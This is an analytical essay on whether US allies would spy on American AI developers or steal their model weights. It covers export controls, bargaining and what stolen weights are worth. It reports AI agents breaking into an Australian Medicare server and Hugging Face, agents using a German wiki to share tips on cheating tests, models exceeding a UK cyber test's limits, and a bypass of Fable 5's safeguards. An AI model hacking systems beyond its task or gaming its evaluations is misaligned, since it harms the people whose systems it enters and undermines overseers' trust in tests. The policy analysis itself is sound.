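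Allies can acquire research methods lawfully, and rather effectively, by hiring the people who know them. Leicht calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". American developers constantly hire each other's researchers, who bring their methods with them, so few secrets last long. For the joint allied project, Leicht imagines hiring about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each. That is expensive, but an ally could do it openly, and the researchers would know how to use the methods. Stealing a document would not guarantee that. He also expects hiring to become less effective as developers share less internally and AI agents do more of the research. If it does, theft would become more tempting.

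### What a theft would put at risk

Leicht's plan depends heavily on trust. He expects that any ally wanting restricted models will have to meet shared security standards covering its companies' cyber defences and ties to China. An ally whose own service had stolen from an American developer could hardly meet them. He also warns in *Cut Off* that the risk of theft and espionage would make developers wary about where they host models, so they would hesitate to build in that country. His plan also needs the developer to lobby Washington on the ally's behalf, which it would be unlikely to do for a government that had just stolen from it.

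A spying scandal would do less damage to other kinds of leverage. ASML's machines would be just as hard to replace if the Dutch service were caught spying on OpenAI, and a threat of tariffs does not depend on anyone's goodwill. So a government that follows Röttger's advice has less to fear from exposure than one that follows Leicht's, at least for its access to AI. A coalition like Dada's would be more vulnerable, because one member's theft could end the deal for all the others, even though they had no say in the theft.

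The loss might extend beyond AI. Leicht expects the United States to retaliate against allies that merely tried to build a rival frontier model, and he told Reed (2026) that tariffs and intelligence cooperation were likely areas for retaliation. Allies would presumably have at least as much to fear after a theft as after a lawful project.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because an American government that is ready to use AI access as leverage over food standards might also cut off a well-behaved ally. The more likely an ally thinks this is, the less it gains from good behaviour and the less it would lose if its service were caught. At least one ally has also taken such a risk before. France relied on American protection when its service recruited spies inside IBM, and it remained an ally afterwards. The claim that the consequences of exposure would be too severe therefore needs evidence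 of what has happened to allies whose services were caught.

### Bargaining and spying at once

The problem with the whole case for restraint is that governments can negotiate with a developer and spy on it at the same time. A trade ministry can hold talks while the intelligence service reads the developer's email, and what the service learns helps the negotiators, even if they don't know where their briefing came from. American intelligence gathered the details of a French offer to Brazil while an American company was competing for the same contract.

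Suppose, for illustration, that access to a model is worth 10 to an ally and its best alternative is worth 2, so it would pay up to 8. The developer asks for 7, and the ally accepts, which leaves it with 3. If the ally's intelligence service had learned that the developer was short of processors and would settle for 4, the negotiators could have insisted on that price and ended up with 6, without having to explain why they wouldn't pay more.

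A stolen copy is much less useful in a negotiation. Suppose it is worth 5 to the ally. The ally would now refuse to pay more than 5 for access, but the developer does not know about the copy and still asks for 7, so the talks fail and the ally has only the copy. Ignoring the cost and risk of the theft, the ally is still better off with 5 than with the 3 it would have gained from a deal. But to use the copy to get a lower price, it would have to admit the theft.

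The objection therefore refutes the claim that bargaining will keep an ally from spying. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a bargaining ally will not steal the weights, since its negotiators would gain more from knowing the developer's plans and prices.

Successful bargaining would give the ally more to lose from a theft and less to gain, but it could also make theft easier. A data centre that runs a model has to hold the model's weights, at least in encrypted form, and under Leicht's plan that data centre would be in the ally's territory. The ally's own citizens would probably guard the building and maintain its power supply. Leicht says that many countries have not begun to think about securing data centres. How much easier theft became would depend on whether the developer or the host controlled the machines.

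## The case that allies would watch the developers without copying models

On the third view, an allied service would read a developer's mail or listen to its meetings to learn what the company has built, what it has not yet released, how safe the unreleased systems are, and what the US government plans to do with them. The service would report this to its ministers but would not copy the model weights.

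Watching the developers would be ordinary foreign intelligence work. Intelligence services exist to warn their governments about events abroad that could hurt them, and a country can want to know about another country's missile without wanting to acquire it.

Watching a developer would also need much less access than taking terabytes of weights from guarded servers. An internal report on what a new model can do runs to a few pages, and the company may send it to executives, lawyers, board members, outside testers and American officials. A service can get the report from whichever of them is most careless. A service that wants to learn Washington's plans might even find a developer easier to spy on than the White House, because the companies negotiate with officials over who may use their models and keep notes of those talks.

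Intelligence services that are barred from stealing secrets for national companies could still watch the developers, since the information would go to their own governments. Being caught spying in this way would probably also harm the ally less than being caught stealing model weights.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, so they told company boards to patch faster, replace systems that no longer receive updates, take unnecessary connections offline and rehearse for break-ins.

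The four allied signatories all run the defensive side of a signals-intelligence agency. The Australian signatory, for instance, heads a centre inside the Australian Signals Directorate, which also intercepts foreign communications. The agencies that would watch the developers have therefore said publicly that they consider the next models urgent. To forecast the next few months, they need to know about models that no customer has used yet.

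But two American officials, one of them from the NSA, signed the same text, which describes the partnership as "deep and transparent". The warning is therefore also evidence that these four allies can get such information by asking. France, Japan and Israel are outside the partnership and cannot count on the same treatment.

Officials told Axios that China and Japan had come closer to Anthropic's Mythos sooner than intelligence agencies expected. Axios also suggested that the June 2026 directive might make American companies wary of showing their most capable models, for fear of more government intervention. If companies start hiding those models, allies will learn less from public releases, and a source inside a developer will be more valuable to them.

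The services also have their own work to protect. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency*, an opinion piece, argues that AI is undercutting the national cyber agency's ability to steal other people's secrets and protect Australia's. This could happen when a service breaks into foreign networks through flaws that the software's makers don't know about. If a new American model finds those flaws and the makers fix them, the service loses that access, so it would want to know about such a model before its release.

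### The Medicare incident

Australia had a more concrete reason to want information from inside a developer. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending.

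Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then found it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file on the server, and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

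OpenAI did not notice the Australian breach until August. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and the company searched billions of test and training runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had recorded the Australian breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

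OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. By October the company had changed its mind. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

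Public warnings and personal contacts did not help in the meantime. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in, which mentioned that an internal OpenAI prototype had taken part. An OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier, and nothing in Information Age's timeline suggests that anybody in Canberra knew. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, says that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally informed. If that is right, OpenAI's security team already had the incident on file when they met.

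Even after the email, the government's information was incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September, Marles said the agent's contacts with three other bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". That seems inconsistent with the later account of a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute.

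Australia would have done better to monitor its own server than to spy on OpenAI. Someone reading the security team's mail could have warned Canberra of the breach as early as 12 August, 29 days before the company did. In the eight weeks before that, OpenAI itself did not know about the breach, so its staff could not have revealed it. To find it earlier, a service would have had to steal the records of billions of runs and search them itself.

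The harm was also small. Albanese called the direct implications minor, but he added that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious, and the case for watching the developers rests on that possibility.

Australia's public response was to demand the information openly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

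A parliamentary committee went further and asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give the Signals Directorate early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reported. An intelligence service would then have a legal right to see unreleased models. But a developer that disliked the condition could train its models in another country, and the government does not plan to introduce its AI legislation until 2027.

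All this is good evidence that an allied government wants to know what happens inside American developers, but none of it suggests that Australia would spy to find out. A government that can compel answers has less reason to spy.

Germany had a similar experience when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in the company's tests, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour during training and testing. Without such a standard, a government cannot assume that it will hear about the next case.

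### Rivals and allies

The best-known argument that states will watch one another's AI projects is about rivals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They worry that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, might dominate all the others, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They argue that rival states would act before either happened.

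A rival would begin with espionage to learn the details of the project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by getting an insider to tamper with the training. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and eventually strike data centres. Each great power knows that the others can do this, so none can expect a rush to build superintelligence to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Espionage is the mildest of these steps, but the others depend on it because a state must know about a project to sabotage it.

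Allies have almost as much reason as rivals to fear that an American developer will lose control of its system, since a system that escaped could do as much damage in Canada as in China. They have less reason to fear domination. Allies worry about depending on the United States, but few expect it to attack them.

The threat of sabotage hardly applies to allies. Japan would not bomb a data centre in Texas, and Washington knows it. The intelligence is so valuable to a rival because the rival could use it to sabotage a project. An ally that learned of a dangerous American project could protect its own networks, complain to Washington or go to the press, but it probably could not stop the project. An ally could also ask about the project before trying to spy on it, which a rival can't usefully do. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore gives allies a reason to want to know about such a project,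 but a weaker reason to take risks to find out.

### What official testing already tells allies

Some allies can learn a good deal without spying. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and it sometimes knows things about American companies' models that the companies do not. On 3 August 2026 it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the limits of a routine cyber test that began on 25 July. Anthropic said it was working with the institute to get more details, AAP reported.

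Australia also has an institute, which has begun testing frontier systems and works with an international network of similar bodies, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the Australian committee's final report proposes letting companies that train models abroad meet its requirements through such a network.

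This channel is limited because an institute sees only what a developer gives it. *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that Dean's security forecast accompanies, illustrates the problem. In it, the leading American company has promised to share models with the British institute before deployment, but it counts only release to outside customers as deployment. It uses its best models internally, and the British government does not know about them. When a leak reaches the press, allied governments are furious to find that they have been shown obsolete models. This is fiction, so it is not evidence of what companies or allies will do. But the model in the Medicare incident was also internal, and testing only models about to go on sale could have missed it.

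Tests also reveal little about release dates or Washington's intentions. The British government's access to developers does not mean that everyone in London is well informed. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked what the government had discussed with the developers (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

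An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the official channel matters. Suppose that V − A is 3 for an ally without one, p is 0.8, C is 0.2, q is 0.05 and L is 8. Then p(V − A) is 2.4 and C + qL is only 0.6, so the operation is worthwhile. For an ally whose institute already supplies most of the same knowledge, V − A might be only 0.5. Then p(V − A) would be 0.4, which is less than 0.6, and the ally would do better not to spy. The third view is therefore strongest for capable services whose governments have no good official source, and for questions that no testing institute can answer.

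### From watching to copying

A service that sets out only to watch a developer may go on to copy its models. Someone who reads the developer's internal mail to learn about the next release will also come across passwords, network diagrams and the names of the engineers who look after the weights. After a few months, the service would have done much of the groundwork for a theft, which it could attempt if Washington cut the ally off.

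The danger depends on the method of spying. Bugging a meeting room or talking to a friendly lobbyist doesn't bring a service any closer to a guarded server. An intruder on the company's network is much closer, but still has to break into the systems that hold the weights and get the file out.

If a developer's security staff found an allied service on their network, they could not tell what it intended and would have to assume that it had come for the weights. The ally might then face the consequences of a theft it had never planned.

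The same suspicion can limit official access. The Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, which is roughly the access a spy would want. A developer that thought an evaluator might report to an intelligence service would show the evaluator less. The ally's government would then learn less by lawful means and have more reason to spy.

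## Whether allies can rely on lawful access to American models

An ally that can count on renting the best American models has much less to gain by stealing one. The risk of losing that access was largely hypothetical until the June 2026 directive, which the US Commerce Department withdrew after eighteen days.

### The eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

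The American government heard about this, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

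Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not apply the order to foreigners alone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested,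 including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

It hardly matters to the allies who was right, because they did nothing to cause the ban in either case. If the government was right, another ban could easily follow, because Anthropic itself doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to such tricks. If Anthropic was right, the allies lost access because of a quarrel between an American company and American officials. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order.

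Lutnick eased the restriction in stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Neither description covers allied ministries or cyber agencies, so a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again while the French government could not.

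Even the listed organisations could lose access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised American agencies early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious flaws in its safeguards, dedicated staff, and computing power for their tests. It made no comparable promise to allied governments, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for international coordination.

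Not everyone who lost access to Mythos 5 regained it. In the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The company no longer needed an export licence to supply foreign partners, but it was consulting the government anyway.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

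Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology away from military-intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The letter required a licence for every foreign person in every country, so Canada and Japan needed the same permission as China. The firm finds no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a requirement.

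The firm also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued opinions that export controls did not cover remote use of software, as long as the user did not receive the underlying technology or code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

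A court ruling against the department would make lawful access safer for allies, but the bill would make it less safe if it became law. A government can also do a great deal in the weeks before a court rules, and this order lasted less than three weeks.

### How allies reacted

The reaction was immediate and mostly angry. Euronews published *'Wake-up call'* (2026) the next day. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that American regulations could arbitrarily cut off their projects. Semafor reported that European officials and others expressed frustration at depending on decisions in Washington.

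Emmanuel Macron, the French president, publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski report the remark second-hand, from an analysis by the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank. The warning supports having European models, although a firm enough promise of access to American ones would also address his concern. During the suspension, Macron still met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the sidelines of the G7 summit in Evian, as a photograph in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* shows.

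The European Commission's July action plan also kept both options open. It warned against dependence on foreign systems but asked for secure access to them.

At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from national AI safety institutes, which test AI models, called for earlier access to relevant American government information before Washington imposed similar restrictions again. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports this from an interview with Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute. The delegates wanted a warning rather than a veto, which suggests that they had little warning in June.

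Woodward and Rogoyski recommended that the British government negotiate access, run what models it can on its own machines, and add the loss of access to frontier AI to the national risk register.

These reported reactions show that allied governments took the loss of access seriously, which is a reason to expect them to act. But everything they proposed was lawful, and none of the reactions mentioned espionage.

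### The rule that favoured allies

American export controls had once treated allies much better than this. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department released the AI Diffusion rule, which King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes as a framework for both AI models and large clusters of advanced chips. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, countries under an American arms embargo could get almost nothing, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls these national quotas unprecedented.

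The rule also placed model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | AI Diffusion rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Advanced chips, and the weights of the largest closed models | Any foreign use of two named models |
| Treatment of allies | Preference for eighteen | No exception |
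| Published criteria | Yes | No |
| Time in force | Dropped after four months, before its main obligations applied | Eighteen days, from the moment of delivery |

Even this rule left out many allies. NATO alone has 31 members besides the United States, so at least thirteen were not among the eighteen. Some allies in the middle group objected strongly.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 without replacing it. Woodward and Rogoyski say it rescinded the rule, whereas Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the allies the rule had favoured had no special status to invoke when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic thirteen months later.

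The rule would not have protected them from his letter anyway. Rozenshtein points out that when people use a model over the internet, the weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights does not affect ordinary customers. Such a control does affect an ally that wants to host an American model in its own data centre, as several of the bargaining plans propose. A favoured ally could have done this fairly easily under a rule like Biden's, but at present it would depend on what Washington decided at the time.

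The rule's short life matters more than its details, because allies will remember it when they are offered a new promise. One American administration gave eighteen allies a published, legally binding preference, and the next took it away within four months, for reasons that had little to do with the allies' behavior.

### Who can use the restricted models

Since July, the ordinary versions of American models have been easy to get again, so a finance ministry that wants help with its paperwork doesn't need espionage to get it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and began opening it to paying customers on 13 October, according to البديل's Arabic-language report *جيميني 4 أرغون* (2026). Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

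Allies' access is less certain for the restricted versions, which have looser safeguards and can do serious cyber work. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved Glasswing partners. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected US organisations could use it. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, did not have it either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

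Britain's position had also worsened. When Anthropic judged the original Mythos too dangerous to release, it allowed only one body outside the United States, the UK AI Security Institute, to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The institute also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, but the ban a few days later still applied to British users. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic then declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, although it gave the model to similar American organisations. The article also mentions fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

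Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the report "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years is "unserious". His view may be too gloomy, since it rests on one decision by one company. But the company made that decision two months after the Commerce Department withdrew its controls, so an ally can evidently lose access to a model without any public order from the American government.

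Google handled Argon in a similar way. It first gave the model to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these partners can use it without the usual guardrails. Google vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams, and forbids them to resell or share that access. A European security company in Fairwind would therefore break its agreement if it passed its access to its national intelligence service. *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* (BOL News) says that Google also takes part in a voluntary American process that gives the US government access to powerful models before release, but mentions no such arrangement with an ally.

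OpenAI did the same in June, when it released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners. The American government had asked for the staggered release, and OpenAI had shared the list with it. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

Washington also has reasons to restrict which allied customers get access. American officials worried that Mythos had reached partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Even an ally that treats the United States well could lose access because of whom its companies do business with.

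### What a guarantee would need

There is little sign that any ally has a guarantee of access to these models, and the June episode shows why a contract with a developer would not be enough. Anthropic obeyed a legal order that it could not override, so businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without notice and without any remedy under their contracts. According to the University of Surrey, where Woodward and Rogoyski work, the two recommend that governments negotiate guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts, which suggests that allies do not already have such guarantees.

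A guarantee would be worth little unless it stopped the Commerce Secretary from sending another letter like the one in June, or at least exempted the ally from it. The department could quickly publish a standing exception for named countries, but a new administration could soon drop it, as happened with the Diffusion rule. Congress could write a more lasting exception into law, but the bill already before it would strengthen the department's power over remote users.

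An ally could instead run the models on its own soil, where an order from Washington could not simply switch them off. This would work best with open-weight models, but they are weaker at cyber work. For a closed American model, the ally would need the developer's consent and probably Washington's. If relations broke down, the ally might keep a working copy, but it would get no new versions, and within months it would be in much the same position as if it had stolen the model.

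A guarantee would also have to specify which models it covered. A promise to treat British customers like American ones would have restored British access to Fable 5 on 1 July, the same day all customers regained it without such a promise. It would not necessarily have given the British government access to Mythos 5.1, since most American customers could not get that model either.

### How much the eighteen days prove

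The ban ended quickly, which is one reason for optimism. Three days into it, Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a fast settlement because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Allies also have some leverage as large customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) is less reassuring, and describes the withdrawal as the latest of several reversals.

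There is little evidence that the allies' complaints made a difference. Lutnick justified the 26 June exemptions by citing Anthropic's progress with American officials. According to DW, he lifted the remaining controls after the company agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them. American institutions got Mythos 5 back first. If allies had been a priority for officials, at least the Five Eyes cyber agencies would probably have been on the list, and there is no sign that they were.

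The ban may also have been short partly because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The order therefore cut off American companies too, which gave them a strong reason to want it lifted. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare to block them. Once developers and their customers can do this, Washington could cut off allies while Americans kept their access. Allies would then have to object without the support of American companies, and a ban might last much longer than eighteen days.

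The case for theft depends heavily on how long a loss of access lasts. If renting a model is worth 10 a year to an ally, it would lose at most 0.5 from a repeat of the 18-day June ban, and less if it used other models in the meantime. No sensible government would risk a scandal for that. But if its ministers saw a one-in-four chance of a dispute that cut them off for a whole year, the expected loss would be 2.5, and it would fall in a year when relations with Washington were already bad. The June episode shows that such a ban is possible, but it is very little evidence of how likely one is.

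Most allies have no access to the restricted models, and the ordinary versions may be of little use for offensive cyber work. Google designed the ordinary Argon to refuse requests that could help an attack, and Anthropic set Fable 5's filters so cautiously that they block many harmless requests. An intelligence service therefore had a reason to steal a model for such work before 12 June, and still had one after the ban ended.

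## What stolen weights would be worth to an ally

An ally that stole a model would gain only what the model could do beyond the best lawful alternative (V − A, as defined earlier). It would gain nothing if it could not get the model to work, which is a common problem with stolen technology, and little if it could soon download a model nearly as good.

### Why stolen designs were often not enough

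A design on paper rarely contains everything needed to copy it. Much of what is missing is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapon designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) and concluded that even bomb design depends on this knowledge. They argued that the world could in a sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons if the designers retired without training successors.

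The first Soviet atomic bomb shows how much work can remain after a theft. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists copied it and tested their version in August 1949, about four years later. Los Alamos, with no design to copy, had tested its first bomb little more than two years after opening. Some of the Soviet delay came from having to find uranium and build reactors, which Fuchs's documents could not supply, rather than from a lack of tacit knowledge.

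Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make a similar argument about combat aircraft in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made existing battleships obsolete. A century later, China spied extensively on American stealth fighters and still struggled to build one as good, especially the engines. Gilli and Gilli think weapons have become so complex that a country copying them needs its own suppliers, test facilities and engineers who have already solved similar problems.

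Stolen secrets can still benefit the country that takes them. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which logged more than 100,000 pieces of information from its informants between 1970 and 1989. The paper sorts these by industry and compares them with changes in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Industries that received more information gained on their West German counterparts over the next few years. The paper estimates that without the spying, the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been somewhat under ten percentage points wider. Most of the benefit came from a small number of very good items, and it was largest in industries already close to the West German standard.

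East Germany's spying brought real gains, but they took two decades, and the country remained far behind. Western export controls also kept it from buying much of what it stole. An ally of the United States can usually buy such technology, so the same secret would be worth less to it.

Stolen model weights avoid most of the difficulties of copying a technology from stolen designs, because the file is the finished product and can be duplicated for free. Running a large model takes some expertise, but companies and universities around the world already do it with open-weight models. A thief might have to write software for an unfamiliar architecture and would lack the tools the developer built around its model. An allied government could hire engineers to solve both problems.

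### Running a model and building the next one

An ally that stole a model's weights would not learn how to train a successor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the theft of weights with the theft of algorithmic insights. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, while it cannot run an insight but can apply it to successive generations of models.

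In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published would have had no new model, but could have improved every large language model they trained from then on. Weights reveal some of the developer's methods, such as the architecture, but do not include the training data or a record of which experiments failed.

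A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to follow it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that insights can keep their value for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon a better method replaces them and somebody else has the same idea.

Methods also spread without spying. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months.

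According to the essay, copied methods still probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Copying also does not remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. The leaders can also copy anything useful that their weaker competitors publish.

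What an ally should want to steal depends on whether it has a serious AI developer of its own. France could give a training recipe to Mistral, which could at least try to use it. An ally without such a developer would have nobody to give the recipe to, so the weights would be more useful to it.

### The hardware for one copy and for an economy

Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so this estimate uses an open-weight model instead. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

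Running it takes more equipment, because the parameters have to be in the fast memory of AI processors. An NVIDIA H200 has 141 gigabytes of such memory, so the minimum number of processors is

**2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 19.9, or 20 in practice**

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and suppliers usually sell these processors in servers of eight. Three servers would provide 24 processors and 3,384 gigabytes, which leaves 584 gigabytes for that text. The thief could compress the parameters to half a byte each and need about half as many processors, with some loss of quality. A closed model might be much larger than Kimi K3. One with 10 trillion parameters would need at least 71 processors at one byte each, or nine servers, which any ally's intelligence service could afford.

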